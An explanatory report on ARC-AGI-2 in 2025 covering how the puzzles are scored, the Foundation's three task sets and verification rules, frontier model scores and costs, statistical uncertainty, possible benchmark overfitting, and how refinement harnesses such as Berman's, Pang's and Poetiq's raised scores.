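# ARC-AGI-2 scores of frontier models and refinement harnesses in 2025

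## How ARC-AGI-2 is scored and what the 85% threshold requires

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It is the second version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, which the AI researcher François Chollet first published in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the new version on 24 March 2025. Two days later it opened a competition on the same kind of puzzle, ARC Prize 2025, with a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 85%.

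People can solve the puzzles without training, and at least two of the Foundation's volunteers solved each puzzle. AI systems scored near zero at the start of the year. The highest score ARC Prize had confirmed by early December was 54% (ARC Prize, 2025). Nobody won the grand prize in 2025, and the best entry in the competition reached 24%. These scores come from different sets of puzzles and from budgets that differ by a factor of several hundred, so they are hard to interpret without those details.

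### One task, from examples to answer

Each puzzle, or task, consists of pairs of coloured grids. Grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. A task typically starts with two to five example pairs, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The solver then gets a test input with no output, and has to infer the rule and produce the missing grid, including its height and width.

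ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes an example that is about as simple as a task can be. All its grids are 2 by 2, and numbers stand for the colours, with 0 for an empty cell. Each input has one coloured cell and three empty ones. In the three examples, a grid with a 1 in the top-left corner becomes four 1s, one with a 4 in the bottom-left corner becomes four 4s, and one with a 6 in the bottom-left corner becomes four 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom-right corner. The rule is to fill the whole grid with the one colour present, so the answer is four 8s. Solving even this task requires going slightly beyond the examples, since none of them contains an 8 or a coloured cell in the bottom-right corner.

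Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several such steps. In one that Chollet and colleagues reproduce, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes form a key, and each shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver must extract shapes and stack them at one side of the grid, and a cue such as a shape's outline colour determines which side. The Foundation chose these combinations deliberately. In the post that launched the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) reported that reasoning models could reliably find the rules in tasks that had only one or very few, but struggled when rules interacted or depended on context.

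An answer counts only if every cell matches, so a 30-by-30 grid with one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. Solvers get two attempts at each test input, as the human volunteers did. ARC Prize says it allows the second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess to resolve, and others might contain ambiguities or mistakes that their makers missed.

Some tasks have more than one test input. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people, 68% had one test input, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four. Strictly, a solver must get all of a task's test outputs right to solve it, but competition scores give partial credit. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the final score is an average over test outputs. The winning 2025 score of 24.03% is consistent with the same practice. It works out to 28 and five-sixths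 tasks out of 120, which is possible if a task with two or three test inputs can earn halves or thirds.

### Three sets of 120 tasks

The Foundation keeps three sets of evaluation tasks and controls access to two of them.

| Set | Who can run a system on it | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation set, 120 tasks | Anyone | Development and self-reported results |
| Semi-private set, 120 tasks | The Foundation, through the interfaces of the companies that make the models; competition entries, on Kaggle's servers | Verified scores of commercial models; live competition ranking |
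| Private set, 120 tasks | Competition entries only, on Kaggle's servers without internet access | Final ranking and grand prize |

Kaggle is a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. A further 1,000 public tasks, ranging from very easy to very hard, serve for training.

Chollet and colleagues distributed the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. A system not tuned to any of them should therefore score about the same on each.

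The sets differ mainly in how likely a system is to have seen the tasks before. Anyone can download the public tasks, so a model trained after March 2025 may have trained on them. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its maker's servers. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time." Nobody sends the private tasks to an outside company. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts record scores only from the semi-private and private sets.

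The rules for the private set also correct a mistake made with the first benchmark. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 private tasks, and the Foundation estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave entrants a little information about what worked on the hidden tasks. In 2025, the live ranking therefore used the semi-private set, and entrants received only one score on the private set, after the competition had closed.

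### Verified, preview and estimated scores

A verified score is one that the Foundation measured itself on the semi-private set. The label dates from 4 November 2025, when ARC Prize announced the ARC Prize Verified programme and a panel of outside academics to audit its testing. ARC Prize had tested selected models on hidden tasks from the beginning, so scores from earlier in the year come from the same kind of test. It introduced the formal label because companies had begun to advertise their own ARC-AGI figures, based on differing tasks and prompts, in product launches and fundraising. The same announcement disclosed the Foundation's first donations from AI companies, five in all. ARC Prize says donors have no influence on scores.

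The testing details here come from the late 2026 version of the Foundation's testing policy. ARC Prize gives the model a task, and the model returns a grid. The model has no web search and cannot run code unless the published configuration declares it. The Foundation runs the test once at a given setting. It normally accepts only commercial models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because it reasons that such companies have customers to satisfy and less to gain from tuning a model to one benchmark.

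There is a separate route for refinement harnesses, which are software that has a model propose a solution, checks it against the task's examples, feeds back the errors and repeats. Developers must publish the full code and supply a notebook that the Foundation can run in under 12 hours for at most $10,000. The harness's score on the public set must also be within three points of the score the Foundation then measures on the semi-private set. Few harnesses take this route. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, every result from a public set is self-reported.

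Some entries on the official leaderboard are provisional. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also cover the older benchmarks, a result labeled "preview" is unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing. (In a model name, such as "o3-preview" for an early version of OpenAI's o3, the word does not indicate the status of the score.) The score, the cost or both may be estimates. One footnote marks an ARC-AGI-2 score that ARC Prize extrapolated from partial results. Another marks costs that it calculated from the prices of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, pending a retest once the tested model was on sale. ARC Prize marks tasks wrong when a model fails to return answers for them, so technical failures can lower a score.

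### What "cost per task" measures

ARC Prize has published a cost beside each score since the launch, because brute-force search could in principle solve the puzzles with an unlimited budget. The cost per task is the total spent on a test divided by the number of tasks. For a commercial model, the total is the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) multiplied by the maker's retail price. The Foundation's test code, *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2024), records each model's prices and their date. The sample entry, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a model that wrote 50,000 tokens in each of two attempts would cost about $1.50 per task, plus a few cents for reading the puzzle.

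This is what a customer would pay. The company's own cost of running the model is unknown, and a price cut would make the same test cheaper.

The leaderboard lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, or about $83 per task for 120 tasks. At launch, ARC Prize put o3-preview's cost at $200 per task in its cheaper setting, which would be $24,000 for the full set. The top score on the leaderboard is therefore the best within the spending limit, and a more expensive system might have scored higher.

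### The conditions of the grand prize

The 85% threshold applied under much tighter limits. ARC Prize's 2025 rules required an entry to reach 85% on the private set without internet access and within Kaggle's compute limit. Entries therefore could not call GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on its maker's servers, and entrants needed a model they could load onto the competition's machines. They also had to release their code before learning their private score, under a licence that puts it more or less in the public domain. Any third-party components had to be open source as well. If nobody qualified, the prize would carry over to the next year.

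The compute limit was four NVIDIA L4 GPUs for 12 hours, which ARC Prize valued at about $50. The Foundation's own documents differ on how many tasks this had to cover. The leaderboard notes list 120, or about $0.42 a task. Chollet and colleagues give 240, or about $0.21 a task, because each submission ran on both the semi-private and private sets within the same 12 hours. The larger number is almost certainly right, because ARC Prize lists all five winning entries at $0.20 a task. Those listings also show that the competition's cost figure is the budget divided by the number of tasks, so it is the same for every entry.

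The rules page gives a third figure, an "approximate $2.5/task efficiency", as a condition of the grand prize. That is $600 for 240 tasks, twelve times what the hardware was worth, so it cannot have been the effective limit. In practice, an entry had an average of three minutes per task on the four processors. A system on the verified leaderboard could spend up to 400 times as much money on each task as an entry could.

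### How precise a score is

With 120 tasks in a set, one task is worth 0.83 percentage points, and 85% means 102 tasks.

The larger uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The 120 tasks in a set are a sample of the puzzles of this kind that the Foundation could have written, and a system might have scored higher or lower on a different sample. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 54% that topped the leaderboard in December 2025, this is √(0.54 × 0.46/120), or about 4.5 points, which gives a conventional 95% range of roughly 45% to 63%. The formula treats each task as right or wrong and the set as a random draw, so the true error is probably a little smaller, but not by enough to matter here.

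The error shrinks to 1.6 points at a score of 3%, but that is still about half the score. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5%, or six tasks, as noise.

If two systems both score around 54% on separate sets of 120 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 6.4 points. Systems on the leaderboard face the same tasks, so some of the chance variation cancels out, and the standard error depends on how often only one of them solves a task. If this happens on 20 tasks, with one system solving 12 of them and the other 8, the first leads by 3.3 points with a standard error of about 3.7, so the ranking could easily flip on a fresh set. The total scores alone don't show how many such disagreements there were, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better.

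The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the rule that a harness's public and semi-private scores must agree within three points. If a system solves about half the tasks and has never seen any of them before, its two scores would differ by more than three points about two times in three by chance alone. Matching the sets for difficulty lowers this figure somewhat, but the rule still looks too strict to separate overfitting from bad luck, and passing it is only modest evidence that a system hasn't overfit.

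The grand prize rules did not adjust for luck, good or bad. A system with a long-run success rate of exactly 85% would have had about an even chance of solving the required 102 tasks on the private set, and one with a rate of 80% would have had about a one-in-ten chance.

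## Scores of commercial models tested by the ARC Prize Foundation

Commercial models solved almost none of the semi-private set in March 2025 and just over half of it in December. Most of that gain came in about four weeks, from mid-November to mid-December. The table lists the main results, all for models without a refinement harness. The setting is the amount of reasoning the tester asks for before the model answers. For OpenAI's models the tester chooses a level from low to "xhigh", and for Anthropic's a token limit, so 16k allows about 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

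| Date (2025) | Model | Setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | GPT-4.5 | no reasoning | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| 24 March | o3-mini | high | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| 24 March | DeepSeek R1 | – | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| 24 March | o3-preview | low | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| 22 April | o4-mini | medium | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| 22 April | o3 | medium | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| June | Claude Opus 4 | 16k | 8.6% | $1.93 |
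| June | o3 | high | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June | o4-mini | high | 6.1% | $0.86 |
| June | o3-pro | high | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| June | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview) | – | 3.8% | $0.81 |
| July | Grok 4 | thinking | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| August | GPT-5 | high | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| November | GPT-5.1 Thinking | high | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | preview | 45.1% (unofficial) | $77 (provisional) |
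| November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64k | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Thinking | xhigh | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | high | 54.2% | $15.72 |

ARC Prize published the figures for March, April and June, and those for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which labels them verified but gives no cost per task.

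The remaining figures are secondhand. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives the Grok 4 and GPT-5 results, citing ARC Prize. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* gives GPT-5.1's cost and Deep Think's score, and TBPN Digest's *Google launches Gemini 3 doubling state of the art on ARC-AGI* (2025) gives Deep Think's cost. The cost of GPT-5.2 Thinking comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro comes from a newsletter article, *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Where these sources give figures that ARC Prize or OpenAI also published, the numbers match.

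### From zero to 16%

GPT-4.5, which answers without first writing out any reasoning, solved nothing in March. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did barely better. R1 scored 0.3%, less than half of one task, probably because it got one of a task's three test outputs right.

ARC Prize estimated o3-preview's 4% score from older puzzles carried over into the new benchmark, not from a full test. It also guessed that the model might reach 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computing per task. Nobody could check this, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model that used less computing per answer. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version scored below 3% at the low and medium settings.

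At the high setting, both models failed to return answers for most tasks. o4-mini answered 11 of the 120 and got 18% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because models did best on the tasks they answered first. It expected o4-mini to score lower in a fuller test, and its June score was 6.1%.

ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports the June results. Claude Opus 4 led with 8.6%, or about ten tasks, while o3 and o4-mini on their high settings solved seven or eight. ARC Prize described this as "common and complete failure" and took the uniformly poor scores as a sign that the companies' systems had the same limitations. The leading models solved too few tasks for their order to mean much.

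In the June table, o3 at high reasoning effort cost $0.83 a task, a third of what o3 at medium effort had cost in April, even though more reasoning should cost more. A cut in OpenAI's retail price probably explains the difference. The table also includes o3-pro, which is still described as "upcoming" in the accompanying text, so ARC Prize evidently updated the figures after publishing the post on 5 June.

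In July, xAI's Grok 4 nearly doubled the previous best score. xAI brought its own results to the Foundation, which tested the model on tasks that xAI could not access. "Before we report performance for any lab, it's not verified unless we verify it," the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A month later, GPT-5 scored six points lower than Grok 4 and cost between a fifth and just over a third as much.

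### Gemini 3, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. It solved about 16 more tasks than GPT-5.1 and cost less ($0.81 compared with $1.17). On the same day, Google announced a score of 45.1% for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer.

In its review of the year on 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6%, although Deep Think had solved about nine more tasks. ARC Prize did not explain the choice, but its leaderboard notes list Deep Think's result as a "preview" and therefore unofficial, which may be why. Deep Think's cost was also provisional, because it was based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. The spending limit can't have been the obstacle, since $77 a task comes to $9,240 for the full set, under the $10,000 maximum.

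ARC Prize ran Deep Think itself and quotes the model's reasoning from that test, so the 45.1% is best read as the Foundation's own measurement, not yet official, rather than just a company's claim. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) cites a verified score on the semi-private set, but this does not settle the status of the 45.1%. The verified score was about 85%, according to an update to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, so it evidently belongs to a stronger version.

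Opus 4.5 lost the top position six days after ARC Prize's review. On 11 December OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, three times GPT-5.1's score, and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 Pro roughly matched the 54% that the startup Poetiq had reached with a harness built around Gemini 3 Pro.

It also put the best models close to an average person. ARC Prize's launch figures gave the average participant in its human tests a score of 60%. The forum post argues that the figure for the semi-private tasks should be 53% or lower, because an average of 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. By either figure, GPT-5.2 roughly matched the participants, though their score may understate what people can do. ARC Prize gave them 90 minutes in total and paid $5 for each solved task, so anyone who wanted to earn more had a reason to skip the hard ones.

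### What longer reasoning buys

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the customer pays for every token of it. A longer chain lets the model try a rule, reject it if it fails on one of the examples, and look for another. In one passage that ARC Prize quotes, Opus 4.5 finds that its solution might not satisfy all of a puzzle's constraints and decides to "explore alternative arrangements". Companies can also run several chains in parallel and take a vote among the answers. When ARC Prize tested o3-preview, OpenAI had the foundation set both a number of samples and a reasoning level.

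Much of this extra work is unnecessary on easy puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro solved one task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task, about 1,400 times as many. The task comes from the first, easier version of the benchmark, according to ARC Prize's technical report. In April, ARC Prize had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale with o3, which consistently used more tokens at high reasoning effort than at medium when both settings produced the same answer.

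The difference on that single task is larger than usual. Overall, Deep Think cost about 95 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize applied Gemini 3 Pro's prices to Deep Think, so Deep Think also used roughly 95 times as many tokens. It solved about 17 more of the 120 tasks, at a cost of around $540 for each additional solution.

Other models show how uneven the return is:

- **o4-mini** went from 1.6% at low to 2.3% at medium and 6.1% at high, while its cost rose from $0.05 to $0.23 and then $0.86. That is an increase from about two tasks to seven, for 17 times the money.
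- **o3-pro** cost nine times as much as o3 at the same setting and scored 1.6 points lower. The difference is two tasks, so it could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** scored 3.8% for $0.813 without a stated limit on its reasoning and 3.4% for $0.804 with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The costs are nearly equal because the limit had little effect. ARC Prize found that Gemini treated such budgets as "very loose guidelines", whereas Claude kept to them better.
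- **GPT-5.2 Pro** cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 Thinking and scored 1.3 points higher, again a difference of one or two tasks.

Pro cost more per task than Thinking because each output token cost twelve times as much, even though OpenAI billed fewer of them. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for Pro and $14 for Thinking. Dividing each model's cost per task by its price gives at most 94,000 tokens for Pro and 136,000 for Thinking.

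GPT-5.1 cost $1.17 a task, which at $10 per million tokens corresponds to about 117,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 Thinking tripled its score with only about 16% more tokens. Longer reasoning can't explain much of that improvement, so most of it must have come from changes in the model, including its training data.

ARC Prize found in April that, within a single test, a model was most likely to get wrong the tasks on which it spent the most time or tokens. Models take longer on hard puzzles and fail to solve them more often at any setting, so this finding is consistent with the benefit of a higher setting.

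### Whether the models had already learned ARC

By the end of the year, ARC Prize believed that some of the progress came from familiarity with its puzzles. Its main evidence is a line in Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize sends the grids to models as rows of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. But green and magenta are the colours used for 3 and 6 when ARC puzzles are shown on a screen. Deep Think could not have worked this out from the digits, so it must have recognised the kind of puzzle from its layout and recalled the colour code from its training data.

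ARC Prize calls this a new form of overfitting. Usually, an overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, so a hidden test exposes the problem. But ARC's hidden tasks closely resemble its public ones, so a model that has practised on many public puzzles may do better on the hidden ones too. ARC Prize thinks this has happened with both versions of the benchmark, and says it cannot tell whether the companies intended it.

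Two companies have acknowledged training on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the dataset, but that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had used only the public training tasks. Anthropic corrected this on 24 November, saying it had also used the public test tasks.

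This evidence does not show that the models had seen the answers. Anthropic says it did not train on the semi-private tasks, and companies must agree not to retain them. A model could have learned the colour code from articles or software about ARC without practising on any puzzles, so the code is weaker evidence than it first appears. Despite its familiarity with ARC, Gemini 3 also made obvious mistakes on dozens of tasks from the older ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, according to Knoop in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025). Such mistakes would be odd if the model had mainly memorised ARC.

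ARC Prize considers much of the progress real. It says reasoning models have some ability to adapt to tasks they weren't trained on, provided their training covered the general area well. But it is "not precisely sure how much" the overfitting helps.

GPT-5.2 scored three times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-2, but OpenAI reported smaller gains on other tests. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, rose from 25.7% to 34.5% without tools. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, it rose from 31.0% to 40.3%. Practice on ARC-like puzzles could explain why the ARC-AGI-2 score rose so much more. So could the all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for getting most steps of a puzzle right.

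The Foundation's routine check for overfitting can't distinguish between these explanations. It compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private sets, which would reveal memorised published answers. But general practice on this kind of puzzle would raise both scores equally.

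## What refinement harnesses added and what they cost

Three refinement harnesses set new records on the semi-private set in 2025, and each scored at least ten points higher than its underlying model alone. In September, Eric Pang's system reached 26.0% and Jeremy Berman's reached 29.4%, both using Grok 4. By early December, a harness from the startup Poetiq had reached 54% with Gemini 3 Pro. Pang's system cost a little under twice as much per task as Grok 4 alone, and Berman's cost 14 times as much. Poetiq's cost 38 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro alone.

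### How the loop works

A harness prompts the model for a rule that might solve the task, either as a computer program or as written instructions, and applies it to the example inputs. If the results differ from the correct outputs, the harness sends the model the rule and its errors and prompts it for a better version. The harness repeats this until a rule reproduces all the example outputs or it reaches its limit on attempts. It then applies its best rule to the test input and submits the resulting grid.

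ARC tasks suit this method because each comes with a few solved examples, so software can check a rule without knowing the answer to the test. As Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) points out, the check is also fast and easy to automate, so a harness can try many rules. Running a program also avoids the misread grids and miscounts that can occur when a model working alone tests its ideas in its chain of thought.

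A rule that reproduces every example can still be wrong. In the 2-by-2 puzzle described earlier, the coloured cell is in the left column in all three examples, so a program that fills the grid with the larger number from the left column would pass the check. On the test input, where the 8 is in the bottom-right corner, it would return four zeros. Harnesses can reduce this risk by finding several rules independently and comparing their answers, but that takes more model calls.

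### Berman's instructions in English

Berman had already used this approach on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. That system had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write up to 500 Python functions per task and scored 53.6%, while ARC Prize put the model's score without it at 14%. For ARC-AGI-2 he kept the evolutionary search but replaced the Python with plain English. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes these steps:

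1. Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions, each explaining how to turn an input grid into an output grid.
2. Further calls to Grok 4, which Berman calls sub-agents, follow each instruction on the example inputs. An instruction's score depends on how many examples come out right, with partial credit for the percentage of correct cells.
3. If no instruction is perfect, Grok 4 revises each of the best five separately. It sees the instruction, the grids it produced, the correct grids and a text diagram of the differences.
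4. If there is still no perfect instruction, Grok 4 receives the five highest-scoring ones in a single prompt and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

Berman's system writes at most 40 instructions per task. Pooling several instructions did not always work better than revising one. Berman found that prompts with more than two instructions exceeded the model's token limit on many tasks, and that the extra context sometimes made its reasoning worse.

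Berman gave up Python because many ARC-AGI-2 rules depend on context and pattern recognition, which made the code long and fragile. An English instruction can refer to "the shape that looks like a key" without defining it. But he acknowledges that code has the advantage of giving the same result every time. A sub-agent may misapply a correct instruction, which then gets a lower score than it deserves.

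Instructions written in English are also expensive to check. If checking one instruction against one example takes one model call, testing 40 instructions on a task with three examples takes 120 calls, in addition to the calls that write them. ARC Prize lists a total cost of $3,648 for Berman's run on the semi-private set, or $30.40 for each of the 120 tasks. The lower figure in Berman's post, $8.42 per task, is for ARC-AGI-1.

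Feedback helps only if the model can use it. Berman reports that models sometimes reasoned for 20 minutes, declared an obviously asymmetrical object symmetrical, and still failed to see the mistake after being corrected.

### Pang's library of programs

Pang kept Python and tried to make the search more efficient. Berman's earlier system started from scratch on every task, even if it had already found a useful idea in another. Pang explains in *arc_agi* that a system that has learned about gravity in one puzzle should be able to reuse the idea in a puzzle about falling objects.

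His system therefore keeps a library of programs. To build it, Pang ran the system once through the 1,000 public training tasks, generating at most one new program per task. This produced only 538 programs because some calls timed out or returned invalid code.

For each task, the system scores every program in its library by running it on the examples. It selects two programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in Grok 4's prompt along with the examples they failed and the differences between their outputs and the correct ones. Grok 4 then writes five new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library. After going through all the tasks, the system makes a second pass with the enlarged library, so Grok 4 writes ten programs per task in total.

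The run cost $476, or $3.97 per task, less than a seventh of Berman's cost. Much of the saving comes from checking programs by running them, which needs no model calls. The figure probably excludes the cost of building the library, which would have added about $400 at the same price per call. However, Pang only had to build it once.

Berman's score was 3.4 points higher than Pang's, a difference of about four tasks, which is too small to show that English works better than Python. The final scores also don't show how much Pang's library contributed, because his system made several attempts and used feedback too. In trials on 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Pang found that showing the model the examples it had failed and the output differences significantly improved performance.

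### Poetiq's harness

Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the harness has the model write code for each task, runs the code, checks the result and fixes any errors. It also combines several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable. A self-auditing step stops the process once the solution seems satisfactory, which avoids paying for unnecessary calls. Poetiq did not train or fine-tune a model for the harness.

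ARC Prize confirmed that the harness scored 54% on the semi-private set. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the exact cost as $30.57 per task, which ARC Prize rounds to $30 or $31. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The harness added 23 points, or 27 to 28 tasks, for about 38 times the cost. A gain this large on the same 120 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

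The harness scored nine points higher than Deep Think at 40% of the cost. Deep Think's provisional cost is based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, so the cost comparison reflects how much text the two systems processed.

TechTalks also reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. Poetiq made that claim about other configurations, and it can't be true of the verified run, which cost $30.57 per task. Gemini 3 Pro alone cost $0.81 per task for at least two attempts, or about $0.40 per attempt at most. With fewer than two requests per task, each of Poetiq's requests would have cost more than $15 on average, about 38 times as much as an ordinary attempt.

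Accounts differ on which models the harness used. AIgazine, a news site, describes a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but ARC Prize describes the verified system as a refinement of Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq announced several configurations together, which may explain the discrepancy. If GPT-5.1 contributed, Gemini 3 Pro's score alone would not be quite the right baseline.

### The same model with and without a harness

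The table compares the three verified systems with their underlying models. The Grok 4 baseline comes from Pang's results table, as reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). The last column is the extra money spent on the whole test divided by the number of extra tasks solved.

| Harness | Model | Model alone | With harness | Extra cost per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | Grok 4 | 16.0% at $2.17 | 26.0% at $3.97 | $18 |
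| Berman | Grok 4 | 16.0% at $2.17 | 29.4% at $30.40 | about $210 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% at $0.81 | 54% at $30.57 | about $130 |

Deep Think's extra solutions cost around $540 each, so all three harnesses were better value than Google's longer reasoning.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. A harness gives the model many more attempts, and Pang's and Poetiq's also run code, which ARC Prize's standard test of a commercial model does not allow. A fairer baseline would give Gemini 3 Pro the same $31 per task, let it write and run programs independently, and choose the most common answers. None of the three verified comparisons has this baseline. Deep Think is a partial substitute because it also uses far more computing to run Gemini 3. Its lower score suggests that running and checking code helped Poetiq's harness more than longer reasoning would have.

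Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that iterative refinement made candidate solutions more alike and lowered performance in his tests. His system generates many candidates and then judges the reasoning behind them, which sometimes lets it choose a correct answer that only a minority of candidates gave. It reached a verified score of 72.9% at $38.99 per task. Pang's trials suggest that refinement helps, but they used easier puzzles and an older model. Feedback may well help when the first rule is nearly right and do harm when it keeps the model working on a bad idea.

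Other comparisons from early 2026 show that the gain depends heavily on the model. Symbolica ran its harness on the public evaluation set with three models:

| Model | Model alone | With Symbolica's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% at $1.37 | 49.6% at $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 59.8% at $2.05 | 70.3% at $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 79.0% at $3.81 | 85.3% at $6.94 |

GPT-5.2's score of 59.8% covers only 107 tasks. Counting the other 13 as wrong lowers it to 53.3% and raises the harness's gain from 10 points to 17. Even then, the harness added most to Opus 4.5, the weakest of the three models. A stronger model leaves fewer tasks for a harness to solve, and those are probably the hardest.

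A model can also be too weak to benefit much. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) tested a harness that ran eight searches in parallel, each with up to nine rounds of repairs. It averaged 56.3% with Gemini 3 Flash but only 4.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This supports ARC Prize's view that refinement still requires a model with enough knowledge of the kind of problem. Across repeated runs of the harness, the standard deviation was about one point or less for these two models and Gemini 3 Pro, far smaller than the gains in the tables.

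The cost also fell quickly. Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported in February that its harness raised Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42 per task. That gain is slightly larger than Poetiq's with Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier, at less than a tenth of the cost per task. Imbue's figures are self-reported, whereas ARC Prize measured Poetiq's.

### Results that only Poetiq reported

In November, before ARC Prize had tested the harness, Poetiq reported beating the human average of 60% on the public evaluation set. AIgazine puts the public score at 61%, seven points above the verified result. Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) provides code for reproducing the Gemini 3 results on the public tasks.

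Poetiq had warned that many models do worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, although it expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. It says it never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the underlying models may have been trained on the public ones. Chance could also explain Poetiq's drop, which is only about one standard error for a comparison between two different sets of tasks.

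The drop is more than twice the three points that ARC Prize's current policy allows between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize still verified the result and now names Poetiq's submission in its policy as an example for others. Land's verified system also slightly exceeded the limit, scoring 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize either introduced the limit later or does not apply it strictly.

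Poetiq also ran the harness with Claude Opus 4.5. It reported accuracy similar to the Gemini version's at about $60 per task, roughly twice the Gemini version's cost. ARC Prize repeats these figures but attributes them to Poetiq. The $60 is about 27 times the cost per task of Opus 4.5 without the harness.

In late December, Poetiq announced a score of 75% on the public set with GPT-5.2 at its xhigh setting, for less than $8 per task. The company said xhigh was probably cheaper than the lower "high" setting because the model reached correct answers sooner. This is plausible for a harness that stops once it finds a satisfactory solution, since a better first attempt means fewer rounds to pay for. Poetiq had also changed its prompt and code, so the improvement over November did not come entirely from the new model.

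ARC Prize does not appear to have verified the 75%. Land's 72.9% was the highest score on the verified leaderboard when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026. Another seven-point drop would have put Poetiq's new version at about 68% on the semi-private set. Its cost might have changed too. Land measured $19.69 per task on the public set, but the official run on the semi-private set cost almost twice as much.

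### Whether the harnesses work only on ARC

After the December announcement, an observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real-world work. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the ARC solver is specialised, but that the company designed the broader "meta-system" behind it for general use.

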